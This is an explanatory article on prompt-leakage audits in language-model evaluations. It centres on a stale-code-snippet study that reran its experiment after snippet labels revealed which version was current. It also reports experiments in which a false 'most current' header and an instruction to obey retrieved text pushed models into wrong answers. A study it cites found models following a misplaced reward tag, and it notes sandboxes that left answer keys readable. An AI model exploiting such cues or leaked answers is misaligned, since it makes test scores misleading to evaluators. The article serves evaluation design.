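# Prompt-leakage audits in model evaluations: keeping freshness cues and target references out of the prompt

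## What a test prompt may show and what it must hide

Prompt leakage is a fault in tests of large language models in which the prompt, the text sent to the model, contains the answer or a hint strong enough to make the answer easy. Many tests measure whether a model can work something out from evidence, such as which of two documents is current, which file in a program contains a bug, or whether a future event will happen. The score measures that ability only if the model has to work out the answer itself. A prompt-leakage audit is a systematic check of everything the model reads for text that reveals the answer or makes it easy.

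Suppose a programmer wants to know how well a coding model copes with outdated code. The model has to write a call to a function named `send_invoice`, and the prompt shows two versions of the function's signature, the line that gives its name and its inputs:

```
def send_invoice(customer, amount)
def send_invoice(customer, amount, currency)
```

The project dropped the two-input version of `send_invoice` last month. The prompt also shows the rest of the file, where another function already passes a currency to `send_invoice`, so a careful reader can infer that the three-input version is current. A model that writes the three-input call has apparently used that evidence.

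If the word "old" appears above the two-input signature, the correct call and the scoring stay the same, but a model can get full marks by reading that one word. File paths can give the same hint less obviously, for example with `archive/billing.py` above one signature and `src/billing.py` above the other. If the task sentence reads "call send_invoice with a customer, an amount and a currency", the model need not look at the signatures at all. A success is recorded the same way for every version of the prompt, so nobody can find the leak from the scores.

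The label and the path are freshness cues, which are parts of the prompt that let the model tell whether a piece of evidence is current or outdated. The task sentence is a target reference, which names or points to the expected answer. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term no-target-anchor prompting for a policy that rules out both, so that the prompt neither names the correct state nor identifies which evidence reflects it.

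Some freshness cues belong in the prompt. The neighbouring call in the invented file is one, and the programmer put it there on purpose. A study of whether models heed date stamps has to include date stamps in its prompts. The designer of a test therefore has to decide early what the model should work out and from which evidence, because without that decision an auditor can't tell which cues are leaks.

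Prompt leakage is distinct from training-data leakage, in which a model has seen test items during training and can recall the answers whatever the prompt contains. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a recent model wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tests, along with reference solutions that were not in its input. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls leakage through training data "parametric leakage" and leakage through the inputs "feature leakage". Security researchers also use "prompt leakage" for a different problem, in which a user coaxes a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions.

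### From the stored record to the model

A test item begins as a record, a row in a file with named fields. The UK AI Security Institute's *Datasets* documentation page describes the records used by Inspect, an open-source framework for running model tests. Each record can hold an input for the model, a target (the ideal answer), an identifier, accompanying files, and free-form extra fields called metadata. For the invoice item, the input is the code and the task sentence, and the target is the three-input call. The metadata might include the commit hashes (codes that identify saved versions of the project) for the two signatures and a note of which signature is current.

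The target and these notes are oracle-only metadata, which the designer keeps for scoring and analysis and the model must not see. They are in the same record as the question. In the documentation's example of loading HumanEval, the problem text is the input, the reference solution is the target, and the tests that grade the answer are metadata.

The next step is to fill in a template, a fixed text with gaps for the fields. The result is the rendered prompt, the exact text sent to the model. Oracle-only metadata is most likely to leak into the prompt at this step. Inspect's template function, whose source code appears on the UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* page, makes every metadata field in a record available to the template. Only the fields that the template mentions enter the prompt, but the function has no list of fields to withhold, so a single placeholder such as `{current_signature}`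 can print the answer. The target is not in the metadata, but custom code that prepares the prompt can also read it, because some designers score answers at that stage.

A second widely used framework, lm-evaluation-harness, works much the same way. Its *Task Configuration* page explains that the `doc_to_text` setting turns a record into the prompt text and `doc_to_target` supplies the gold answer. Both settings draw on the same record. In a worked example in the framework's *Your First Task*, the prompt setting contains `{{question}}` and the answer setting contains `{{answer}}`, so writing `answer` instead of `question` in the prompt setting would put the gold answer into the prompt.

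Designers often want a stored field in the prompt, so none of this is a defect in the software. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide shows a test in which the model can request a hint, which the program then fetches from the metadata and sends. The frameworks cannot distinguish intended hints from answers.

A model-visible field is any text the model reads, including headers, identifiers, tool results and error messages that come from outside the template. If a programmer names two snippets `inv-07-old` and `inv-07-new`, and the program prints those names as headers, the programmer has added a freshness cue without changing the task. An opaque identifier avoids this by distinguishing items without describing them, as in `inv-07-a` and `inv-07-b`. The letters have to be assigned at random, because if "b" always marks the current version, the letter becomes a freshness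 cue.

The order of items can reveal the answer in ordinary datasets too. One multiple-choice example in *Your First Task* lists three wrong answers followed by the right one. This is harmless as written because the prompt includes only the passage and the question. If a later editor added the options to the prompt in that order, lettered A to D, the answer would always be D, and any solved examples in the prompt would show the model the pattern.

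Agents are models that act over many turns, so they receive new text after the test has begun. If an agent runs the two-input call, Python's error message names the missing required argument, `currency`, and the next prompt therefore contains the answer. Whether that counts as a leak depends on what the designer wants to measure. An agent with internet access may also find a published solution. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses the broader term "solution contamination" for any case in which a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution, including walkthroughs found online.

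The record goes last to the scorer, which compares the reply with the target. The scorer should have the oracle-only metadata because it needs it for this comparison. But if a test allows several attempts, anything the scorer sends back after a wrong answer is also a model-visible field.

### Two places to enforce the rule

Designers can keep freshness cues and target references out of prompts while building the dataset, scan each prompt for them just before it goes to the model, or do some of both, as many do.

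Construction is the stage when a person can read an item for its meaning. If the neighbouring call is removed from the invoice file, for example, nothing in the evidence shows which signature is current. A designer who enforces the rule at this stage rewrites the item until the evidence is sufficient, or drops it, rather than adding a small hint to give it a right answer. A human reader can also catch a paraphrase such as "the version we moved to in March", which contains no suspicious word. But the designer cannot inspect text that is added later, such as headers, generated identifiers, tool results and edits to the template.

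At run time, the whole rendered prompt is available for checking, whatever its sources, along with the oracle-only values for that item. The usual tool is a static check, which automatically scans text for forbidden words, values or fields without calling the tested model. For the invoice item, it might search for "old", "current", "deprecated" and the two commit hashes. The scan finds only what someone thought to list, so it would miss the March paraphrase, and a naive search for "old" would also flag "folder" and "threshold". Searching for the answer is awkward here because the three-input signature belongs in the prompt as evidence. The programmer has to exempt the evidence from the search, so the scan misses any hint inside it. A scan can stop the call or flag the record, but it cannot repair the item. If it stops more calls in one condition of an experiment than in another, the two conditions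 no longer contain the same questions.

Some designers rely less on scanning for leaks by using allowlist projection, which builds the prompt only from an explicit list of permitted fields. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a project that adopted this method after its prompts had included the answers. A permitted field can still contain a hint in its text, because allowlist projection controls only which fields are included. Leaks that remain after a filter or check has run are called residual leakage.

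Besides using all of these tools, an auditor can read the prompts. The harness's `--write_out` option is for inspecting rendered prompts, and the documentation shows it with a limit of five items. Reading five prompts is a good way to catch a broken template, which spoils every prompt, but if only one record in fifty contains a hint, a random sample of five would miss it about nine times in ten.

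Reading and scanning a prompt can show that it contains a cue, but the same cue can strongly affect one model and barely affect another, so finding out whether a model uses it requires running that model. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option, then moved the tag to a wrong option without changing the question. The models chose the tagged option on 97–100% of the items. With the tag removed, they still answered 72–78% correctly on average, so a test without tags would not have revealed their reliance on it. Models trained on the same questions without tags followed the misplaced tag on only 12–16% of items in the main comparison.

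### What a leak does to a comparison

Most experiments compare conditions, called arms. The treatment arm gets the thing under study and the control arm does not. Suppose the true success rates are 80% with the treatment and 40% without it. Suppose also that half of the items leak, that these items are as hard as the rest, and that the model always answers them correctly. The observed rates then depend on which arms have the leak.

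| Arm in which half the items leak | Treatment | Control | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Both | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Control only | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Treatment only | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

A leak that affects both arms equally still shrinks the difference between their success rates. If *p* is an arm's true success rate and *l* is the share of its items that leak, the observed rate is *p* + *l*(1 − *p*), because the leak turns failures into successes. The weaker arm has more failures, so it gains more. If half the items leak, a control arm with a true rate of 40% rises to 70%, while a treatment arm with a true rate of 80% rises to 90%. The observed difference is (1 − *l*) times the true one, which in this example is 20 points instead of 40.

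A leak in the control arm alone shrinks the gap more. The gap falls by *l*(1 − *p*), which here is half of 60 points, or 30 points. If more than two thirds of the control items leaked, the control would appear to beat the treatment. Smaller gaps are also harder to distinguish from chance, so detecting the 20-point gap in the table with the same confidence takes about three times as many items as detecting the true gap, and detecting the 10-point gap takes about fifteen times as many.

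*Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) reports two leaks. An early control arm roughly tied with the treatment arm because the control's error messages already contained the fix, and success criteria pasted into the prompts had given answers away in every arm.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the model always uses the hint. If it does so only a fraction *u* of the time and otherwise performs as usual, *l* becomes *l* × *u* and the score is distorted less. But *u* may differ between models, as Jia and Wu's results suggest, and that would distort comparisons between them too. If two models both truly succeed on 40% of items, but half the items leak and only one model uses the hints, that model would score 70% and the other 40%.

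Every leak in the table raises a success rate. In a test that measures how often models fail, the same effect hides the failures. Suppose the invoice test measures how often an outdated signature misleads a model, and the rate without labels is 60%. If half the items are labeled "old" and the model ignores the outdated signature whenever it sees the label, the measured rate falls to 30%. If all the items are labeled, it falls to zero. The programmer would conclude that outdated code is harmless, even though the coding assistant will encounter unlabeled outdated code in daily use. Weng and colleagues saw something close to this in their pilot experiments, where strong models disregarded the outdated snippets when the prompt named the intended version.

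## Outdated code snippets: a study that had to rerun its experiment

Coding assistants often search a project for relevant code and add it to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the search index is weeks old, the search can return a version of a function from before a recent change. The snippet comes from the right project and has the right function name, so little about it indicates that it is outdated. In May 2026, Weng and colleagues published an experiment testing whether models ignore outdated snippets or copy them into new code.

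The researchers had to run the experiment twice because the snippet labels in the first run could reveal which snippets were outdated. They noticed this only when they audited their prompts before submitting the paper.

### Seventeen functions in two versions

The test items come from the public histories of five Python projects: click, flask, httpx, requests and rich. A script searched recent commits (saved changes to a project) for functions whose signatures had changed. It stored the version before each change as the outdated snippet and the version after it as the current one. The study excluded test functions, repeated changes to the same family of functions, and changes that its automatic scoring could not detect. The search produced 31 candidates, and 19 passed a review. The study then gave each current snippet to Qwen, one of its two models, and kept the 17 items for which Qwen wrote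 the correct call. Five of these came from rich and three from each of the other projects. The two signatures differ by one argument in 13 items and by two or three in the other four.

In each item, the model has to finish a short function, the wrapper, by calling a helper function from the project. The five arms of the experiment differ only in the helper snippets shown below the task. One arm has the current version, one has the outdated version, and one has no snippet. The other two have both versions, one with the current version on top and the other with the outdated version on top.

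Both models were small and already old when the study came out. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct is an open seven-billion-parameter code model. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper relative of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches new GPT-4.1 series of language models for developers* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists its knowledge cutoff as June 2024. By October 2026, the list of current models in *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

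A program scored the answers against two patterns for each item, one for a call in the current form and one for a call in the outdated form. The main measure is the stale-reference rate:

stale-reference rate = answers that match the outdated pattern ÷ all answers in the arm

An answer passes if it matches the current pattern and not the outdated one. The study separately counts answers that match neither pattern, because they are not evidence that a model followed an outdated snippet.

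| Snippets in the prompt | Qwen: outdated calls | GPT-4.1 mini: outdated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0/17 | 0/17 |
| Outdated only | 15/17 | 13/17 |
| None | 0/17 | 0/17 |
| Both, current first | 4/17 | 5/17 |
| Both, outdated first | 4/17 | 5/17 |

Both models usually wrote the outdated call when given only the outdated snippet, and never did when given only the current one. The difference between these two arms is 88.2 percentage points for Qwen and 76.5 for GPT-4.1 mini. Fifteen of Qwen's 17 items changed from one arm to the other, all in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to change in either direction, that would happen about once in 16,000 experiments. The size of the effect is far less certain than its existence, since the 95% interval for Qwen's 15 out of 17 is about 66% to 97%.

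Most of the errors were the kind expected from copying. In 22 of the 28 outdated answers, the model left out an argument that the current helper needs. In five, it passed an argument that the helper no longer takes. In the last, Qwen wrote its own helper in the old form and called it.

The authors had selected the items on which Qwen succeeded with the current snippet, so its perfect record there is not a finding. To check how much this selection mattered, they ran Qwen on all 19 items from before the screening. It again made 15 outdated calls, a rate of 79%, so the screening had raised the estimated rate by about nine percentage points. GPT-4.1 mini, which was not used in the screening, passed 15 of the 17 items with the current snippet.

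The results from the arm without snippets are harder to interpret than they look in the table. Each model passed one item, a call to the common `Session.get` in requests, and matched neither pattern on the other 16. Weng and colleagues take this as a sign that an outdated snippet misleads models, because it turns general failure into a specific wrong answer. But in their printed example prompt, the helper's name appears only in the snippet. Without the snippet, a model would have to guess the name as well as the arguments, so it would have been very unlikely to write the outdated call.

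A baseline is fairer if it leaves the model some way to succeed. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a project whose existing code demonstrated good practice. Agents that also had a written standard agreeing with the code chose the better practice in 100% of decisions. Agents whose standard demanded the worse practice chose the better one in 0%, and agents with no standard did so in 33%. The agents without a standard could learn from the code and sometimes did, so this is better evidence that outdated guidance can be worse than none.

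### Why the prompts hide the current version

Weng and colleagues had earlier run two pilot experiments, one with snippets for the wrong version of a library and one with snippets from a different library. The tasks often named the intended library or version. Strong models followed the task and treated the snippets as optional, so the snippets looked harmless. They concluded that such a prompt may measure how well a model ignores retrieved text when the task has already given it the right answer.

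Two later studies measured effects of this kind in newer models. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects, each with an instruction file, the notes that a coding agent reads before it starts work. The file specified one convention, while all the existing code used another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code precedence over documentation wherever the two disagreed. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The sentence belonged in the prompt because it was the treatment being tested. If every prompt had included it, the same agents would have seemed to follow outdated files only rarely.

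The wording of the task can have a similar effect without any such rule. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs in three real projects whose instruction files contained an outdated line. In one project the line named a folder that had since moved. The agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report described only the general area of the fault, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. The two kinds of report described different bugs, which may explain part of the gap.

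Weng and colleagues adopted their no-target-anchor policy in response to the pilots. Commit hashes and freshness labels stay in the oracle-only metadata, and the model sees only the wrapper, the task and the retrieved snippets.

They enforce most of this while building the dataset. If an item makes sense only when the prompt reveals the current version, they drop the item rather than change the policy. At run time, the program runs a light static check before calling the model. The forbidden phrases include "current HEAD" (Git's name for the commit a programmer is working from), "stale context", "old commit" and "target commit". The policy also bans explicit references to the current or outdated helper in the local task.

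Some material makes such a policy easier to enforce. In *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories*, Yadav (2026) tested memory systems for coding assistants, including one from Yadav's own company. Yadav worded the old and new facts identically except for the value, and a program rejected any item whose wording hinted at recency. Code snippets can't be that uniform, because each function has its own body, comments and style. It helps that Weng and colleagues took their two versions from neighbouring commits, which usually leaves little time for the style to change. Versions several years apart might differ in other ways that show which is newer, such as newer Python syntax.

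### What the audit found

Before the final evaluation, the researchers checked every field visible to the model: the local context (the wrapper and its file), the headers above the retrieved snippets, the identifiers in those headers, the task text and the optional metadata. They found a fault in the identifiers, which in the preliminary prompts contained terms specific to the experimental arm and so could reveal whether a snippet was current or outdated.

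Even a careful designer can easily overlook a label like this, because it is there for bookkeeping: it lets a researcher reading hundreds of results see which version each one belongs to. A list of forbidden phrases may not help. The program calls one of the arms `stale_context_only`, and a simple search for "stale context" would miss a label built from that name because it has an underscore instead of a space.

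Mohammadi and colleagues had a related problem with test names. Their models had to update code for fictional new versions of programming libraries, and excerpts containing test names revealed some of the update rules. The researchers replaced the names with a count of tests per file. They also discarded runs from four earlier versions of their sandbox, the closed environment in which the models worked, because those versions had left answer keys or other revealing files readable.

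Weng and colleagues replaced their labels with opaque identifiers such as `ctx-sig-001-a` and `ctx-sig-001-b`. They used a hash function to assign the letters to the versions. Its output looks random but is always the same for the same text, so anyone who reruns the script gets the same letters. The current snippet is "a" in nine items and "b" in eight. The file that links letters to versions stays outside the prompt.

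They then reran all five arms with both models, 170 answers in total, and excluded the first run from their evidence. Reusing the old answers from the arm without snippets, which had no labels to leak, would have saved some calls. But any change in a hosted model between the two runs could then have looked like an effect of the snippets.

The researchers also ran an automatic leakage check over all 85 rendered prompts (17 items in each of the five arms). They released a summary of the check, five complete prompts, the file that links letters to versions and the script that replaced the labels.

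Checking rendered prompts is worth the trouble because a project's records can be wrong about what it sent. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) describes 60 calls to Claude for which the file names and result tables recorded two prompts, A and B. Because of the way the program imported its default text, all 60 calls used a third prompt, C. Nobody had kept the requests, so the auditors worked this out from the code. Anyone who had checked prompts A and B for leaks would have been reading text that no model received.

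### The two runs side by side

The paper's appendix compares the excluded run with the final one.

| Measure | Excluded run | Final run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, outdated snippet only: outdated calls | 14/17 | 15/17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, outdated snippet only: outdated calls | 14/17 | 13/17 |
| Both models together | 28/34 | 28/34 |
| Qwen, rank-order effect | 0 points | 0 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini, rank-order effect | −17.6 points | 0 points |
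| Overlap between the items that misled each model | 75% | 75% |

The main result hardly changed in the rerun. Qwen made one more outdated call and GPT-4.1 mini made one fewer, and 12 items misled both models in each run.

That does not show that the labels were harmless. The 28 outdated calls come from the arm with only the outdated snippet, where a leak can have the least effect. Labeling the snippet as outdated does not supply the current signature, and the task is still to call the helper in the snippet. In the arms with both versions, the same label would reveal which one is current. For those arms, the appendix gives only the rank-order effect, which is the stale-reference rate with the outdated snippet first minus the rate with the current snippet first. If the labels had prevented, say, four outdated calls in each order, this difference would not have changed.

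The rank-order effect for GPT-4.1 mini is the only figure that changed noticeably. In the excluded run, the model made three fewer outdated calls on the 17 items when the outdated snippet came first, a difference of −17.6 points. In the final run, the order made no difference. By the same calculation that gave one in 16,000 for the main effect, chance alone would produce a split as lopsided as the one in the excluded run at least one time in four. The old labels could also have caused it, perhaps because a label marking a snippet as outdated is more noticeable at the top.

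The runs may also differ for reasons unrelated to the labels. Weng and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked the most probable next piece of text. Even so, the result for at least one item changed when they repeated Qwen's runs with the current snippet. This setting removes deliberate randomness, but the underlying calculations can still vary slightly. *Instability Floors* (2026) attributes this variation to the hardware and to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch. In tests at temperature 0, three of four models on local machines showed no variation, while a model hosted by an outside company still showed some. GPT-4.1 mini also ran on its provider's servers.

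Small numerical differences can change a model's answer only where two answers are almost equally likely. *M-GATE* (2026) makes this point about grammar and translation tests, where the variation left at temperature 0 comes from the few items with such near-ties. The arms with both snippets probably have more near-ties than the others, since their prompts contain two nearly identical signatures and nothing marks the current one.

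How often this happens depends on the test. In Yadav's test of a memory system, which used a Qwen model of the same size on 130 questions, the share of outdated answers varied between 0 and 1.5% across runs at temperature 0. When Mohammadi and colleagues repeated trials of their agents in separate batches, 4.8% of the matched pairs disagreed. At that rate, one or two of GPT-4.1 mini's 34 answers in the mixed arms would change between runs. Removing the rank-order effect would take at least three changes that push the difference the same way. Ordinary variation may therefore explain part of the shift, or all of it if these items are unusually close calls.

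One run of each version isn't enough to separate the two explanations; that would take several runs with the old labels and several with the new ones. Another set of equally meaningless labels would also help, because any change to a prompt can change a close choice. The data don't support a claim about what the labels did, and Weng and colleagues don't make one. They also leave the excluded run out of their evidence.

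### A possible hint in the order of the arguments

The authors print one rendered prompt, for a function named `_nullpager` in click. In shortened form it looks like this:

```
Local file context:
    generated/call_site.py
    def invoke_target(stream, color, generator):

Task:
    (finish the wrapper by calling the helper below)

Retrieved repository context:
    [CONTEXT id=ctx-sig-001-a]
    def _nullpager(stream, generator, color)
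        (body of the function)

(answer with a short piece of Python code only)
```

This prompt is for the arm with only the outdated snippet. In the arm with only the current snippet, the label ends in "b" and the signature is `_nullpager(stream, color)`. The mixed arms contain both snippets. A separate system prompt asks for code without explanation and describes the local file and the retrieved snippets as the available evidence about the project.

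No word in the prompt refers to age, but the wrapper takes `stream, color, generator`, while the outdated helper takes `stream, generator, color`. The wrapper lists the current version's two arguments first, in their current order, and then the one that only the outdated version uses. A script would produce this order if it copied the current signature and then added any other arguments the outdated version needed. If the other 16 wrappers follow the same rule, each begins with the correct list of arguments, but this reading is based on a single example, and the others may differ.

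A word list would not catch this kind of hint, because every word in the wrapper is necessary. A script with access to the oracle-only metadata could catch it by counting how often the wrapper's argument order matches the current signature and how often it matches the outdated one. Putting the arguments in alphabetical order would remove the hint.

An auditor who does not know what to look for might ask another model to read the prompts. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery (2026)* describes such an audit, done after a reviewer raised the possibility of leaks. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the variable names and descriptions for clues to which variable causes which, once with the original names and once with disguised ones. The paper treats the result as an informed opinion rather than a measurement. A model might also detect the order of the arguments in the wrappers, but a script is more reliable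 once the auditor knows to check for it.

It is doubtful that the tested models used the order. On the `_nullpager` item, both models made the outdated call when they had only the outdated snippet, and Qwen also made it in both mixed arms.

The number of arguments may matter more. A fair wrapper has to offer every argument that either version needs, because a missing one would rule a version out. A model that tends to use every argument it is given will prefer the longer signature. The current version has the longer signature in at least 11 of the 17 items, since 22 of the outdated answers left out a new argument and each item can account for at most two of them. Such a model would often pick the current version without working out which one is newer.

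This would help to explain why the models made only four or five outdated calls in the mixed arms. The prompt there deliberately contains nothing to mark the current snippet, so a model that picked at random would choose the outdated one about eight or nine times in 17. Some answers may have matched neither pattern, which would lower the count. The models may also have learned some of these libraries in training, although that would favour the outdated version wherever the change came after the training data. Weng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the presence of the current snippet, but this doesn't explain how the models recognised it. In `_nullpager`, the outdated signature is the longer one, and Qwen chose the outdated call in both orders, though a single item proves very little.

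A new dataset could settle this by making the outdated signature the longer one in half of the items. Xu and Wu balanced their projects in a similar way, using each of their 16 kinds of coding convention in both directions. In some projects, for example, the instruction file asks for `print` while the code uses logging, and in others it is the reverse. A general preference for `print` or logging then favours neither the file nor the code.

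### Would a real assistant know the date?

A developer might object that the prompts leave out information a real assistant could have, since a retrieval system can record which commit a snippet came from and print the date above it. Weng and colleagues suggest something similar as a remedy that would need its own tests. They answer that prompts with and without such details are both important but test different things. Their own prompts show what a model does when the snippets are its only evidence about the state of the project, while a prompt with a commit date shows whether the model uses the date. Other researchers have measured the effect of adding explicit expiry dates to documents and stored memories.

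*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use an update stated in the prompt. The prompts described a change to a Python library, such as the removal of a function and the name of its replacement, and asked for code that used the new form. The 11 models, which included CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, adopted the change at least partly in about 75% of their answers, but much of that code failed to run. Full documentation helped, though many answers still failed. So stating what is current does not guarantee correct code, at least for models of that age. In *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), which tests code generation for particular library versions, the version is part of the question, so hiding it would make the test meaningless.

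The reply is a sound defence of the design, but the 15 out of 17 is not an estimate of how often assistants go wrong in practice, and the authors don't present it as one. They chose the snippets themselves instead of running a real search, and they call the outdated-only arm an upper bound. The model also has almost no chance of being right in that arm, since the current signature appears nowhere in the prompt. The experiment does not measure how often a real search returns only the outdated version.

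Unlike the two models, present-day agents can also look around the project and run the code. Mehtiyev and colleagues studied 732 agent runs in which an instruction was outdated, corrected or removed. In one project, the outdated line was a command for running tests in a folder that had moved. The agents used the old path in 78 of 80 runs, yet they fixed the bug in 79 of 80, as they did with the corrected line. Across the projects, they usually found the right place within a few steps. Newer models evidently still start from outdated information when given it, but an agent with tools has a chance to notice and try something else. This takes extra work. Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more tool calls per run with the outdated test command than with the correct one.

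## Outdated documents and memories: what a date or a question's wording gives away

Weng and colleagues kept dates out of their prompts but suggested that commit dates might help a real assistant. How much a date would help depends on how well the model can use it. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested this in *Stale-Document Poisoning* by showing models the same old document under different dates. They then compared the effect of changing the date with the effect of stating when the document stopped applying.

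Their dataset contains 317 knowledge reversals, questions whose official answer has changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. Each item has a former answer and a current one, each with a supporting document. The documents come from official sources that carry dates, so an outdated document was correct when it was published.

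### A date compared with an expiry date

For 50 of the reversals, official sources show clearly when the old rule stopped applying. The model reads the old document in two prompts, one with an evaluation date before the change and one with a date after it, and chooses between the former answer and the current one. A program confirmed that the document, question, options and instructions were identical within each pair. An item based on *Chevron* might look like this (the wording is invented):

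```
Document, dated 1990:
    Courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

Date of the question: 2020        (2025 in the second prompt)

Extra line in some conditions:
    This rule applied until 2024.
```

The former answer is right in 2020 and wrong in 2025. The researchers ran each pair with the dates alone, with the expiry date in a sentence, and with the expiry date in a small table. They measured how far the model's reliance on the document changed:

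applicability gap = share of former answers while the document is valid − share of former answers after it has expired

A perfect model has a gap of 100 points, while a model that always follows or always ignores the document has a gap of zero. The four models were two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with the parameter count in billions after the name.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry date in a sentence | Expiry date in a table |
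|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 6 points | 18 points | 42 points |
| Llama-8B | 4 points | 30 points | 28 points |
| Qwen-72B | 12 points | 100 points | 100 points |
| Llama-70B | 14 points | 94 points | 100 points |

With dates alone, Qwen-72B switched from the former answer to the current one on 6 of the 50 items, and Llama-70B on 7. These counts match the gaps exactly, so neither model switched in the wrong direction on any item, and they gave the same answer at both dates on the other 44 and 43 items, respectively. With the expiry date in the prompt, Qwen-72B switched on all 50 items in either format. Llama-70B switched on 47 with the sentence and on all 50 with the table.

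Ahmed and colleagues conclude, fairly, that capable models can apply an explicit rule about validity but do not reliably infer it from ordinary dates. However, the dates alone do not determine the answer. A document from 1990 may still hold in 2025, and a reader who has never heard of the 2024 decision cannot tell whether it does. The dates-only prompt tests whether a model knows about the change and applies that knowledge when needed. If the prompt also gives the expiry date, the model only has to see that 2025 comes after 2024.

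Measurements inside the models give some support to this reading. The researchers identified groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, that helped turn the evaluation date into an answer. In Llama-70B, one group accounted for 39% of the date's effect on the answer, 36% of the effect when the model compared two ordinary dates, and 35% when it compared a number with a threshold. The groups in Qwen-72B were more specific to time and contributed little to the number task. Each figure comes from only ten items.

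The expiry line is easy to miss in an audit. "This rule applied until 2024" doesn't state the rule that came next, so a search for the expected answer wouldn't flag it. But the line turns a test of legal knowledge into a comparison of two years, at least for the larger models. The bare date in the same prompt is a much weaker freshness cue and changed few answers. The table can't replace a trial with the tested model, since all four models date from 2024 and results already differ greatly between the two sizes.

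### Two dated versions side by side

A date alone can be a very strong cue if the prompt contains something to compare it with. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests what happens when an assistant has stored several versions of a fact, such as the team a cyclist rides for. The benchmark has 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020. In one experiment, Murshed placed chosen statements in the prompt and asked two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, for the current value. He ran each prompt with and without the year of each statement.

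| Statements in the prompt | Qwen, no years | Qwen, years | GLM, no years | GLM, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 99.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Current, then outdated | 31.4% | 92.5% | 59.2% | 93.8% |
| Outdated, then current | 85.0% | 97.0% | 63.7% | 97.2% |
| Outdated only | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the current statement came first, adding the years raised Qwen's accuracy by 61 points. Picking the statement with the later year requires no knowledge of cycling and is always correct in this dataset. When the prompt held only the outdated statement, the year didn't help, because the current value was missing. For the same reason, commit dates wouldn't help in the stale-code study's arm with only the outdated snippet.

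The order of the statements was also a cue for Qwen, which tended to repeat whichever value came last. It would have scored 85% accuracy on a test that always put the newest statement last, and scanning the text would not have revealed the problem. GLM was much less sensitive to order. Murshed tested both orders, which revealed this difference between the models.

Showing the years in every prompt would have hidden one of the benchmark's main results. Murshed compared a store that keeps every version of a fact with one that keeps only the latest. Both stores ranked the same statement first for all 468 test questions and differed only in the other four statements passed to the model. Without years, Qwen answered 32.7% of the questions correctly from the first store and 98.3% from the second. With years, it answered 98.3% correctly from both. For GLM, adding years shrank the difference between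 the stores from 29.5 points to 1.5.

This result fits a leak that reaches both arms and shrinks the gap between them. But a real system might also have the years, and a developer who can print them may not need the second store. Only some memory systems return such dates. Murshed reports both conditions, so developers can find the result that applies to their system.

### A false label and an instruction to obey

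Dates and expiry lines are true, but a prompt can also wrongly describe an outdated document as current, or tell the model to follow whatever it has retrieved. Ahmed and colleagues tested both on their medical questions with the two small models. For questions that a model answered correctly without any document, they measured how often an outdated document made it answer incorrectly. The neutral header gave the document's year, and the other header also called it the "most current" documentation. The instruction told the model to follow the dated document if it conflicted with what the model already knew.

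| Prompt | Qwen-7B: answers made wrong | Llama-8B: answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral header | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" header | 61% | 34% |
| Neutral header and instruction | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" header and instruction | 76% | 66% |

The instruction roughly doubled the error rate. In each model it made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none, out of 51 questions for Qwen and 53 for Llama. The false label by itself had a large effect on Qwen and no clear effect on Llama. When the instruction was also present, the label had no detectable effect on either model.

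An auditor who tested the label only in prompts that contained the instruction would therefore have judged the label harmless. With the instruction, Qwen already followed the document on most questions, so the label could change few answers. Auditors should test a cue in the prompt where it will appear, and again if the surrounding instructions change.

The instruction would look like a good idea in a test that used only current documents. With the same instruction and the up-to-date document, each of six Qwen and Llama models answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. Such a test would show that models can read a document and repeat its advice, but not whether they notice when the advice is out of date.

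Outdated documents can still mislead newer models. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, abandoned 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine after reading one, compared with 12 of 46 in law and 2 of 18 in software, though the software sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. A designer who measures a cue's effect on medical questions therefore can't assume the same effect on code.

### A value that changes during the task

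In all of these experiments, the evidence was fixed before the model began. In *EnvOS*, a framework for testing agents that operate software, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a record after the agent had read it, then varied what the agent saw just before its final decision.

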